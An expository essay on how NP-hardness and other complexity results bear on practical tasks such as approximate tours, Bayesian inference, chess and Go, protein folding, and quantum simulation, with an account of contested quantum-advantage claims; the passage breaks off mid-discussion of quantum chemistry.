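Helsgaun's tour of the Korean bars was usable months before the proof was complete, and a slightly longer tour would have served nearly as well. Theorists measure the quality of such answers by the approximation ratio, which limits how far an algorithm's answer can be from the best possible one. For minimization problems, Arora's *Approximation schemes for NP-hard geometric optimization problems* defines it as a number α such that the value of the algorithm's answer is at most α times the optimum on every instance. An algorithm with a ratio of 3/2 therefore never returns a tour more than 50% longer than the shortest. For maximization problems, the ratio is at most 1, and a ratio of 7/8 means that the algorithm always reaches at least 7/8 of the maximum.

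An approximation ratio allows for inexact answers, but it is still a worst-case measure because the guarantee covers every instance. A polynomial-time exact algorithm for any task in the table below would prove that P = NP, yet the ratios differ enormously.

| Task | Best ratio guaranteed in polynomial time | Ratio that is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour of points in the plane | any ratio above 1 | exactly 1 |
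| Shortest tour when detours never save distance | just under 3/2 | anything below 123/122 |
| Shortest tour with arbitrary distances | none | any ratio at all |
| MAX-3SAT: satisfy as many three-variable clauses as possible | 7/8 | anything above 7/8 |
| Maximum clique: among n people, find the largest group who all know each other | little better than 1/n | 1/n^0.99, for example |

### Guarantees for tours

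With arbitrary distances, a small change to the reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem rules out every approximation ratio. Suppose towns joined by a direct road are at distance 0 and all other pairs are at distance 1. The shortest tour then has length 0 if some tour uses only direct roads, and at least 1 otherwise. An algorithm with a ratio of even a million would have to return a tour of length 0 whenever one exists, because a million times 0 is 0. It would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

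As Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, notes, people usually care about distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found an algorithm with a ratio of 3/2 for this case:

1. Find the cheapest set of links that connects all the cities. Removing one link from the shortest tour also leaves a set that connects them, so the cheapest set costs no more than that tour.
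2. Some cities now have an odd number of links. Pair these off as cheaply as possible with Edmonds's matching algorithm and add a link for each pair. A tour of just these cities splits into two such pairings if one takes alternate links, so the cheaper pairing costs at most half the shortest tour.
3. Every city now has an even number of links, so some route uses each link exactly once. Follow it, but skip any city already visited. By the triangle inequality, skipping never adds distance.

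Nobody improved on this ratio until 2021, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by 10⁻³⁶, according to *Approximating the Held-Karp Bound for Metric TSP in Nearly Linear Work* (2024). If the shortest tour were as long as the observable universe is wide, this would tighten the guarantee by about a nanometre. The same paper cites Michael Lampis's proof that a ratio of 185/184 would imply P = NP, and Lampis and two co-authors have since extended this to any ratio below 123/122. Guaranteeing a tour within 0.8% of the shortest is therefore NP-hard, but nobody knows the best guarantee an efficient algorithm can give between 0.8% and 50%.

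Arora found in 1996 that every ratio above 1 is achievable when the cities are points in the plane and distances are measured in a straight line. His algorithm draws a square around the cities at a random offset, divides it into four, and keeps dividing until no square contains more than one city. The tour may cross the dividing lines only at evenly spaced points called portals. The algorithm starts with the smallest squares. For each way a tour might enter and leave a square, it records the shortest route through the cities inside, then combines these routes into routes for the larger squares.

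Forcing the tour through portals lengthens it only slightly. The portals are furthest apart on the lines that divide the largest squares, but the random offset makes any given line unlikely to be one of these. Each time the spacing doubles, the probability that a line has that spacing halves, so each level of division adds the same expected detour. There are about log n levels for n cities, so with about (log n)/ε portals on each side of a square, the total detour is likely to be at most a fraction ε of the length of the shortest tour.

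Arora's original algorithm took n^(O(1/ε)) steps. *A Linear Time Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP* (Mömke and Zhou, 2024) reduced this to 2^(O(1/ε))·n in the plane, which grows only linearly with the number of cities. If the constant in the exponent is 1, guaranteeing a tour within 1% of the shortest still takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, steps per city. If a strengthened version of the exponential time hypothesis holds, this dependence on ε is essentially the best possible. Arora acknowledges that his algorithm is "not competitive with existing implementations of other TSP heuristics".

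The heuristics that work best have no useful guarantee of this kind, but a linear program can bound the error in their output on each instance. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes an instance with 1,904,711 places around the world. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,755,912 metres long. A lower bound from 2007 proves that no tour is shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres, so Nagata's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest. A tour from June 2003 was already within 0.083% of that bound. New records since May 2013 have shortened the tour by only 16 km, and the remaining gap is 3,538 km. Most of that gap is probably due to a weak bound, so the tour may be much closer to optimal than anyone has proved.

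### Limits on approximation

The goal in MAX-3SAT is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A clause with three different variables is false under only one of the eight settings of those variables, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A program can match this average without randomness by fixing one variable at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses. *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (Håstad, 2001) proves that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on 7/8 is NP-hard.

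Ordinary reductions are too fragile to prove this. Trevisan points out that when Cook's reduction turns a no-instance into an unsatisfiable formula, it is easy to satisfy all but one of the clauses. An approximation algorithm could therefore give nearly the same answer for yes-instances and no-instances. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of the early 1990s provided a reduction that leaves a large gap between the two. It implies that any certificate for an NP problem can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The checker accepts every genuine certificate and has a fixed chance of rejecting anything offered for a no-instance.

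Håstad designed a checker that reads three bits of a certificate and tests only whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. It accepts a genuine certificate almost always and a false one barely more than half the time. Each possible test is a condition on three variables and is equivalent to four clauses. If the condition fails, exactly one of its clauses fails. So if at most about half of the conditions can hold at once, at least about an eighth of the clauses must fail, which gives the limit of 7/8. A more elaborate checker extends the result to fully satisfiable formulas.

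Gaussian elimination solves the odd-or-even conditions themselves when all of them can hold at once. If only 99% can, finding an assignment that satisfies more than 51% is NP-hard, and random guessing already satisfies half.

Theorists have less evidence about typical formulas. *Approximation of constraint satisfaction problems*, a set of slides, considers random formulas in which the number of clauses grows faster than n, the number of variables. Even the best assignment satisfies barely more than 7/8 of the clauses. An algorithm with a ratio better than 7/8 could therefore certify that such a formula is unsatisfiable, because it would have found a better assignment if all the clauses could be satisfied at once. The best known certification methods need on the order of n^(3/2) clauses, and according to the slides there is no consensus on whether fewer would be enough.

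In a network of n people, returning any single person guarantees at least 1/n of the largest clique. In *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007), David Zuckerman proved that guaranteeing a fraction of 1/n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε above zero. With a million people and ε = 0.1, that fraction is about 1 in 250,000.

A trick with pairs explains why the limit is so severe. Any network of people can be turned into a network of pairs of people, where two pairs are linked if their first members are the same or know each other, and their second members are also the same or know each other. If the largest group in the original network has k people, the largest in the new one has k² pairs. A ratio of 1/4 on the new network therefore gives a ratio of 1/2 on the original. Repeating the trick brings the ratio as close to 1 as desired, so an algorithm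 with any constant ratio could be turned into a nearly perfect one, which the PCP theorem rules out unless P = NP.

The ratio also depends on what one counts. Suppose that among 1,000 people, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else has 400 members. Finding it is the same task as removing the fewest people, here 600, so that everyone left knows everyone else. An algorithm for this version achieves a ratio of 2. It repeatedly picks two remaining people who don't know each other and removes both, until no such pair is left. Any solution must remove at least one person from each of these pairs, so the algorithm removes at most twice the minimum. But twice 600 is more than 1,000, so the algorithm can remove everyone and still meet its guarantee.

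Zuckerman's theorem means that someone with a clique problem can't assume even a rough answer will be easy to get, but the instances they need to solve may still be easy. If nobody in a network has more than 30 contacts, no clique can have more than 31 members, and a program can find the largest by searching each person's contacts separately. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of people.

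### Bayesian inference

Some cognitive scientists model perception, language learning and reasoning as Bayesian inference, in which a person revises probabilities in light of evidence. Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, so it seems implausible that brains do it. Defenders of these models often reply that brains only approximate it.

The formal results are about Bayesian networks. Such a network has variables, arrows that lead to each variable from its "parents", and a table for each variable that lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In a small medical network, for example, arrows might lead from flu and hay fever to sneezing. A typical inference task is to compute the probability that a sneezing patient has flu.

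Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode a SAT formula. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016) uses a construction that represents each variable of the formula as a fair coin toss. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes another variable whose parents determine its value, and the last of these variables is true when the whole formula is true. If the formula has n variables and s of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy it, the last variable is true with probability s/2ⁿ, which is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

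A rough estimate can't distinguish 1/2ⁿ from zero, so this argument leaves approximate inference open. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby closed that gap in 1993. Suppose a program could estimate any probability, given some evidence, with an error that is always below 1/2. One could use it to solve SAT:

1. Treat the truth of the formula as the evidence, and ask for the probability that the first variable is true.
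2. If the estimate is above 1/2, the real probability isn't 0, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. Otherwise the real probability isn't 1, so some satisfying assignment makes it false. Fix the variable at that value.
3. Do the same for each remaining variable, then check whether the resulting assignment satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, no assignment does.

Always answering "50%" estimates any probability to within 1/2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error for all Bayesian networks, even with a single piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable. Randomised algorithms probably don't help either, because one that achieved a smaller error with high probability would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

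In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij used such results against the cognitive scientists' reply. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most likely given the observations. It is NP-hard to find the best combination, to find one whose probability is close to the best, or to find one whose probability exceeds any fixed threshold between 0 and 1.

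Kwisthout and colleagues argue that modellers' approximate algorithms run quickly and perform well only on some inputs, while modellers claim that their models cover all inputs. If a modeller can say what is special about the inputs that people actually face, the exact computation may be feasible too. For example, finding the most probable explanation takes polynomial time when the network's treewidth is small. The restriction on inputs then makes the task tractable without approximation.

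This objection is sound against appealing to approximation alone, but approximation can sometimes help, as Kwisthout's later survey makes clear. When no variables have been observed, a program can estimate an event's probability by sampling. For each sample, it gives every variable a random value according to its probability table, parents first. It then counts how often the event occurs across the samples. Ten thousand samples put the estimate within one percentage point of the true probability about 95% of the time, however large or complex the network is. Computing the same probability exactly is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

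When there is evidence, the program can discard the samples that contradict it. This works if the evidence is fairly probable, but if its probability is one in a million, getting 10,000 usable samples takes about ten billion attempts. Dagum and Luby found a better method in 1997 for networks in which changing the parents' values never changes a variable's probabilities by too large a factor. Networks that encode SAT violate this condition, because their tables contain zeros and ones. Huggins attributes the difficulty of inference to near-determinism. Kwisthout's survey adds that there must also be few pieces of evidence, a condition Huggins leaves out. With many pieces of evidence, even networks that are far from deterministic are NP-hard to approximate.

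None of these conditions limits treewidth, so they cover networks on which exact inference is infeasible. Combining approximation with a restriction on the inputs can therefore make inference feasible when neither would alone. A cognitive scientist who relies on this still has to show that the restriction holds for the situations people reason about.

It is also unclear what approximation would mean for a mind. Kwisthout (2015) notes that computer scientists usually require only that an answer's value be close to the best value. But a diagnosis can be almost as probable as the best one and still name an entirely different disease. In *Approximating Bayes*, Levy (2025) finds problems with three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference by doing some other computation.

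### Chess and Go

People can also replace a hard task with a different one. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that drives worse than a person. The owner can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. In chess and Go, the substitution is easier to miss because the hard task and its substitute are both called "chess" or "Go".

The complexity results for chess and Go concern the task of deciding, for any position on an n-by-n board, whether the player to move can force a win. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this task is EXPTIME-complete for chess, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in 2^(p(n)) steps for some polynomial p, where n is the size of the input, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so neither task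 can be solved in polynomial time, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any conjecture.

The hardness results for chess and Go depend on the exact rules. Robson's proof for Go uses the basic ko rule, which forbids immediately recapturing a stone if that would restore the previous position. Some rule sets forbid repeating any earlier position, and nobody has determined the exact complexity of Go under those. If a chess game must end within a number of moves polynomial in the board size, as a generalised fifty-move rule would ensure, the problem can be solved with polynomial memory. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial memory lies outside P.

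Chess on an 8-by-8 board has a fixed number of positions, which John Tromp estimates at about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴. With a table of the correct result for each position, a program could look up any of them in constant time. Such a table is far too large to build, but that is because of the number of positions, not the theorem that chess is EXPTIME-complete on n-by-n boards. A theorem of this kind implies little about a particular board. Draughts is also EXPTIME-complete on n-by-n boards, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that the ordinary 8-by-8 game, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

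To beat a person, a program only has to make fewer or less serious mistakes. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions per second. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. It used neural networks to estimate which moves were promising and who was ahead, so it had to search only a small share of the possible continuations.

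Superhuman programs can still be far from perfect. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In later tests, their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, mainly because KataGo misjudges the safety of large ring-shaped groups of stones. Ordinary amateurs can beat their program, and one strong amateur learned to use its strategy against KataGo.

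Gwern writes that chess and Go "have already fallen" despite their computational difficulty. This is true of matches against people, but the programs' victories aren't evidence against the theorems about n-by-n boards, because those theorems were never a reason to expect the programs to lose.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines its function. In a common simplified model, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985, each amino acid is either water-repelling (H) or water-attracting (P), and the chain occupies neighbouring points of a grid without crossing itself. The energy falls by one unit for each pair of H's that are next to each other on the grid but not along the chain. The chain HPPH, for example, has its lowest energy when it bends into a square, which brings its two H's together.

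In 1998 two groups proved that finding the lowest-energy shape in this model is NP-hard, one for a square grid and the other for a cubic grid. William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast approximation algorithm that guarantees about 3/8 of the maximum number of contacts for long chains on a cubic grid. A structure with only 3/8 of the contacts would be of little use to a biologist.

Natural proteins are far from arbitrary instances of the folding problem. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions relative to the one before, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Evolution has favoured sequences that reach a stable shape quickly and reliably, and that shape needn't have the lowest possible energy. Biologists knew this decades before they could predict structures accurately. It was a good reason not to infer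 from NP-hardness that the structures of natural proteins would remain unpredictable, although a fast physical process can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without searching for the one with the lowest energy. It looks up related sequences from other organisms and passes them, along with the protein's own sequence, to a neural network trained on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined. The related sequences contain clues to the shape because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

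In CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict newly determined protein structures that the organisers withheld from entrants, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

Later tests found several limits:

- **Coverage.** In DeepMind's 2021 predictions for human proteins, the program was confident about 58% of amino acid positions and very confident about 36%. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape.
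- **Precision.** Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues reported in 2024 that predictions differed from laboratory structures by a median of 1.0 ångström. Two laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystals differed by 0.6.
- **Dependence on relatives.** Accuracy drops substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available.
- **Proteins with two shapes.** Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold in 2024 on proteins that switch between two folds. Of seven such proteins outside the training data, the program found both folds for only one.

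AlphaFold's success refutes the forecast that the NP-hardness of folding would prevent computers from predicting the structures of most natural proteins. The forecast did not account for the fact that evolved sequences differ from arbitrary ones, that a structure about one ångström off is still useful, or that a program can learn from known structures instead of minimising energy.

AlphaFold's success doesn't refute the NP-hardness proofs or provide evidence that P = NP, because AlphaFold doesn't solve the problem in those proofs. It also doesn't show that the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary sequence is easy to find. Most random chains of amino acids have no evolutionary relatives to compare and probably don't settle into a single stable shape, so the program's record on natural proteins provides little evidence about them.

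## The difficulty of simulating quantum mechanics

A physicist needs 2ⁿ complex numbers to describe n quantum particles that each have two levels, such as up and down. Each combination of levels has one number, called its amplitude, whose squared size is the probability that a measurement will find that combination. Three particles have 8 amplitudes, and 50 particles have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At 16 bytes each, the amplitudes of 50 particles take up 18 petabytes, about twice the memory of Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Each additional particle doubles the number of amplitudes, and 300 particles have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

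These figures apply to only one method of simulating quantum mechanics, just as n! applies only to solving the travelling salesman problem by checking every order of cities. They therefore don't establish that quantum simulation is hard in practice because it is hard in theory, though the commenter on Gwern's essay used it as an example of such a task.

In *2^n is exponential, but 2^50 is finite* (2017), Aaronson compares two ways to simulate a quantum circuit, a sequence of basic operations (gates) on qubits. A program can store all 2ⁿ amplitudes and update them gate by gate. It can also compute one amplitude at a time by adding up the contributions of all the paths through the circuit. The second method takes little memory, but its running time is exponential in the number of gates, so it is hopeless for 1,000 gates. Aaronson and Lijie Chen found a compromise that takes little memory and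 d^(O(n)) time for a circuit with d layers of gates. In 2017 a group mostly at IBM used this idea and others to compute all the amplitudes of a 49-qubit circuit in 4.5 terabytes of memory, a two-thousandth of what storing them all at once would take. Aaronson thought that cleverer methods might extend the limit to 60 or 70 qubits but would still take exponential time.

### Dynamics, ground states and sampling

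The common statement that simulating quantum mechanics is "not in P" is unproved, and it lumps together at least three tasks that belong to different complexity classes.

Simulating dynamics means predicting the result of a measurement on a quantum system after it has evolved for some time. The input is a simple starting state, a time and a Hamiltonian, which is a sum of energy terms that each involve only a few particles. In the yes-or-no version, the task is to decide whether the measurement will give 1 with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3, given that one of these holds. Seth Lloyd proved in 1996 that a quantum computer can simulate such systems in polynomial time, so the task is in BQP. Every problem in BQP also reduces to it, which makes it BQP-complete, because one can design a Hamiltonian whose evolution carries out any chosen quantum computation. A classical polynomial-time algorithm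 for dynamics could therefore be used to factor large numbers in polynomial time.

BQP is conjectured, but not proven, to be larger than P. Adding up paths takes only polynomial memory, so a proof would also show that some problem solvable in polynomial memory lies outside P, which is the open question mentioned earlier in connection with chess. The conjecture isn't known to follow from P ≠ NP. Ran Raz and Avishay Tal gave evidence in 2018 that quantum computers might keep an advantage even if P = NP.

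The ground state of a system is its state of lowest energy. Finding that energy is at least as hard as SAT, because a formula can be encoded as a system in which each variable is a particle and each clause is an energy term that adds one unit when the clause is false. The lowest energy is then zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Quantum Hamiltonians can also contain terms that conflict in ways no formula can express. Alexei Kitaev proved in 1999 that deciding whether the lowest energy is below one threshold or above a slightly higher one is QMA-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Julia Kempe, Kitaev and Oded Regev later extended the result to Hamiltonians whose terms involve at most two particles each. Theorists therefore expect that even quantum computers can't find every system's ground-state energy in polynomial time.

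In the sampling task, the input is a quantum circuit. Measuring all n qubits at the end gives a string of n bits, usually a different one on each run, and the goal is to produce strings with the same probabilities. If an ordinary computer could do this exactly for every circuit in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse to one of its lower levels. Most theorists think the hierarchy doesn't collapse, although this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

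Real devices make errors, so the relevant task is to simulate them approximately, which may not be asymptotically hard. In 2022 Dorit Aharonov and four co-authors found a polynomial-time classical algorithm for sampling from random circuits in which every gate has a fixed error rate, but it is far too slow to use. Sampling from noisy random circuits may thus be easy in the sense of the Cobham–Edmonds thesis and still be infeasible at the sizes people build.

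### Entanglement and tensor networks

Many states of n particles can be described with far fewer than 2ⁿ numbers. If the particles are independent, the amplitude of a combination is the product of one amplitude per particle, so 100 numbers describe 50 particles, two for each. Entangled particles can't be described separately in this way. Suppose two particles are always both up or both down, with equal probability. The amplitudes for up-up and down-down are 1/√2, and the other two are zero. If these amplitudes were products, a zero for up-down would mean that either the first particle's amplitude for up or the second's for down was zero. But then up-up or down-down would also be zero.

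A tensor network gives each particle a small table of numbers and links the tables to represent entanglement. In the simplest kind, the matrix product state, the particles form a line and each has one matrix for up and one for down. To get the amplitude of a combination of ups and downs, a program multiplies the corresponding matrices and adds up the diagonal of the result.

For example, suppose 50 particles are either all up or all down, with equal probability. The up matrix can have a 1 in its top left corner and the down matrix a 1 in its bottom right corner, with zeros elsewhere. The product of an up matrix and a down matrix is zero, so every mixed combination has amplitude zero, as required. Apart from a scaling factor, these two-by-two matrices are enough to describe the state, even though every particle is entangled with the rest. In general, the number of rows, known as the bond dimension,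 has to grow exponentially with the entanglement between the two sides of a cut through the line. Describing 50 particles with 100-row matrices takes about a million numbers, or 16 megabytes.

In 1992 Steven White introduced the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for finding the matrix product state with the lowest energy. It was very accurate for chains of particles, and theorists took two decades to explain why. The explanation covers gapped chains, in which the second-lowest energy exceeds the lowest by at least a fixed amount, however long the chain is. Matthew Hastings proved in 2007 that the entanglement across any cut through the ground state of such a chain stays below a fixed limit. In 2013 Zeph Landau, Umesh Vazirani and Thomas Vidick found an algorithm that provably computes these ground states in polynomial time. Without the assumption of a gap, finding a chain's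 ground-state energy is QMA-complete.

In two dimensions, the entanglement across a cut usually grows with the length of the cut. A matrix product state that snakes through an L-by-L grid therefore needs a bond dimension exponential in L. Physicists can instead link each table to its neighbours on the grid, but computing exact predictions from such a network is intractable in general. *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the company Multiverse Computing, reports that the computation needed to work with these networks scales as steeply as D¹³ for bond dimension D, compared with D³ for a line, so doubling D multiplies the work by as much as 8,192 on a grid and by 8 on a line. Belief propagation is an approximation that needs much less computation because it treats the links leading to each table as independent of one another. It is exact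 for networks without loops and unreliable when many short loops carry strong correlations.

The difficulty of simulating a quantum system depends as much on the length of time simulated as on the system's geometry. When particles start out independent and then interact, entanglement typically grows linearly with time, so the bond dimension a tensor network needs grows exponentially. Tensor networks can therefore often simulate the early part of an evolution even when simulating the rest is impractical.

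Chemists most often use density functional theory, which doesn't use amplitudes. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the ground-state energy depends only on the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. The density is a function of three coordinates, however many electrons there are. The formula that turns a density into an energy is called a functional. Its difficult part is the same for every molecule, so a fast way to compute that part would make all ground-state chemistry easy. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that computing that part exactly is QMA-hard. In practice chemists use approximate functionals, with running times that typically grow as the cube of the number of electrons. These are accurate enough for much of chemistry, but their accuracy isn't guaranteed, and they fail on some molecules.

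### Google's 10,000 years

Since 2019 several companies have claimed quantum advantage, meaning that their devices performed a computation that no ordinary computer could match. These claims are an unusually direct test of forecasts about difficulty, because each came with an estimate of the resources an ordinary computer would need, and rivals had every reason to try to beat that estimate.

Google was the first to claim that a quantum computer had performed a task beyond the practical reach of classical computers. Its 53-qubit Sycamore chip drew a million samples from a random circuit with 20 cycles of gates in about 200 seconds. The samples were mostly noise. Google scored them by how probable they were under the ideal circuit, on a scale from 0 for random bits to 1 for a perfect device, and estimated a score of 0.002 for the largest circuits. A classical program needed to match only that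 score, which Google estimated would take a million processor cores 10,000 years.

The replies came quickly. For its figure in the table, IBM assumed that the Summit supercomputer could store every amplitude on its disks. The other figures are from the review by Kshetrimayum and colleagues.

| Year | Classical method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google's estimate | 10,000 years |
| 2019 | IBM's estimate for Summit with disk storage | 2.5 days |
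| 2020 | Estimate for Summit with a better order of multiplication | 195 days |
| 2021 | Actual run on GPUs, but with correlated samples | 5 days |
| 2021 | Actual run on 512 GPUs with independent samples | 15 hours |
| 2024 | Actual run on 1,432 GPUs, three million samples | 86 seconds |

The 15-hour run took advantage of the chip's low score. A circuit is a tensor network, and cutting one of its links reduces the computation needed but halves the score. The researchers cut eight links, which left a score of about 1/2⁸, or 0.004, still higher than Sycamore's. The 2024 run was faster than the chip and nearly four billion times faster than Google's estimate, though on different hardware. According to Kshetrimayum and colleagues, it is widely regarded as the first strong refutation of the claim.

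### IBM's magnets and D-Wave's spin glasses

The next two claims concerned dynamics. In June 2023 IBM used its 127-qubit Eagle chip to simulate magnets kicked regularly by a magnetic field. IBM also tried two kinds of tensor network, which became inaccurate as entanglement grew, and estimated that an exact matrix product state for the longest evolution would need an impossibly large bond dimension. It concluded that the chip outperformed the best classical methods.

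Within two weeks, other researchers had posted better simulations. One group gave its tensor network the same layout as the chip and used belief propagation. For evolutions of five steps, the group computed the average magnetisation in under 10 seconds on a laptop and matched exact results to about 14 decimal places. Another group needed about 2 seconds per data point. Belief propagation suits the chip's layout because the qubits form large hexagons, so a path has to go through many qubits before it closes a loop. One of IBM's networks had been a square grid, which needed 68 dummy qubits to fit the chip's layout and had many more short loops. For evolutions of 20 steps, nobody has exact results, and the classical methods disagree at some field strengths. It is unclear which results are right at those settings, and that uncertainty isn't enough to support a claim of quantum advantage.

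In 2025 the company D-Wave used a quantum device to simulate spin glasses, which are magnets with random couplings, as they passed through a phase transition. It estimated that matching its largest runs with matrix product states would take the Frontier supercomputer millions of years and about as much electricity as the world uses in a year. But matrix product states are poorly suited to three-dimensional materials. Researchers who used two- and three-dimensional tensor networks with belief propagation got smaller errors than D-Wave's device on square and diamond lattices and similar errors on cubic lattices. For a fixed evolution time, the computation their method required grew only linearly with the number of qubits. According to Kshetrimayum and colleagues, these researchers didn't attempt the most complex lattices, the largest three-dimensional ones or the longest evolutions. D-Wave's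 claim could therefore still hold for those cases, but nobody has yet shown that the better classical methods fail there.

Google, IBM and D-Wave each estimated how long certain classical methods would take, which gives an upper bound on the difficulty of the task, and mistakenly presented it as a lower bound. Complexity theory can't supply a lower bound, since nobody has proved even that BQP differs from P.

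### Claims that still stand

In December 2024 Google reported a larger sampling experiment on its Willow chip, which has 105 qubits and lower error rates. The experiment took under five minutes, and Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 10²⁵ years to do the same. An improvement as large as the one that overturned the 2019 claim would still leave that estimate above 10¹⁵ years, and no classical computation appears to have come close to matching the experiment. The main weakness is that nobody can check the samples, because scoring them requires the ideal probabilities, which only a classical simulation could provide. Google instead inferred the score from circuits that are easier to simulate.

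Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of 2025 avoids some of this difficulty because its output is a number that another quantum computer could confirm. The chip runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures a different qubit. Without the disturbance, the qubits would return to their starting state, so the measurement shows how far the disturbance has spread. The version that Google considers hard for classical computers runs this sequence twice, and physicists call the result a second-order out-of-time-order correlator. For 65 qubits, the measurement took 2.1 hours per circuit, and Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. Google also showed that such measurements can reveal an unknown property of a physical system, but that demonstration used 34 qubits, whose amplitudes fit into 275 gigabytes.

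This claim has held up so far, even though a factor of 13,000 is far smaller than the one that disappeared between 2019 and 2024. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) reports that the method that worked against the IBM and D-Wave claims does not work here. In November 2026 two papers made progress on simulating qubits arranged in a line. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with a rigorous guarantee for the first-order version on random circuits. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) gives one that also handles the second-order version on typical circuits. It works because chaos, usually considered an obstacle to simulation, makes many small contributions cancel. Both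 papers leave open the case of a two-dimensional grid, which is how Google's qubits are arranged. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) still counts the recent experiments as strong evidence that such correlators are typically hard for classical computers in the right conditions.

*IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reports that IBM's new claims rest on three experiments. In one, IBM and the company Algorithmiq simulated how information moves through an irregular material. IBM (2026) states that in the eight months after the problem was posted on a public tracker, no classical method produced reliable results across the whole range studied. Different classical methods gave conflicting answers, so the researchers had no reliable classical answer to check the quantum results against. Instead, they deliberately varied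 the noise and repeated the computation on several IBM processors, and the results remained stable. This stability rules out some errors, but not an error that all IBM processors share.

IBM and the University of Chicago took a different approach to verification. They replaced random circuits with structured ones that reveal errors while the computation runs, and proved that the new sampling task meets the same hardness criteria, according to *Quantum computer completes verified task beyond practical reach of classical simulations* (2026). *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, September 2026) describes an IBM computation that might take a supercomputer a century. All of these claims stand for now, but they are only months old, and it took about five years to refute Google's first claim completely.

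### Ground-state chemistry

People most often propose using quantum computers for chemistry, usually to compute a molecule's ground-state energy. The QMA-completeness of the general problem is a poor guide to how hard this is in practice. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer can simulate any natural process with at most a polynomial slowdown. So if quantum computers can't find a system's ground state in a reasonable time, the system probably won't reach it by cooling either, and will get stuck at a higher energy, as glass does. The ground states that chemists observe are therefore mostly ones that some efficient quantum process can reach, much as evolution has favored proteins that fold quickly. This argument doesn't settle whether ordinary computers can find them too.

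*Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines the question in its title. An exponential advantage requires that the quantum computation take polynomial time on typical molecules and that the best classical methods take exponential time on the same molecules.

Quantum phase estimation, the standard quantum algorithm for finding a ground-state energy, starts from an approximate state and succeeds with a probability equal to the squared overlap between that state and the true ground state. Lee and colleagues calculated this probability for clusters of iron and sulphur atoms, using simple starting states, and found that it fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms. For FeMo-co, the eight-metal cluster that the enzyme nitrogenase uses to turn nitrogen into ammonia, the probability was about 10⁻⁷, so the algorithm would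 need about ten million repetitions.

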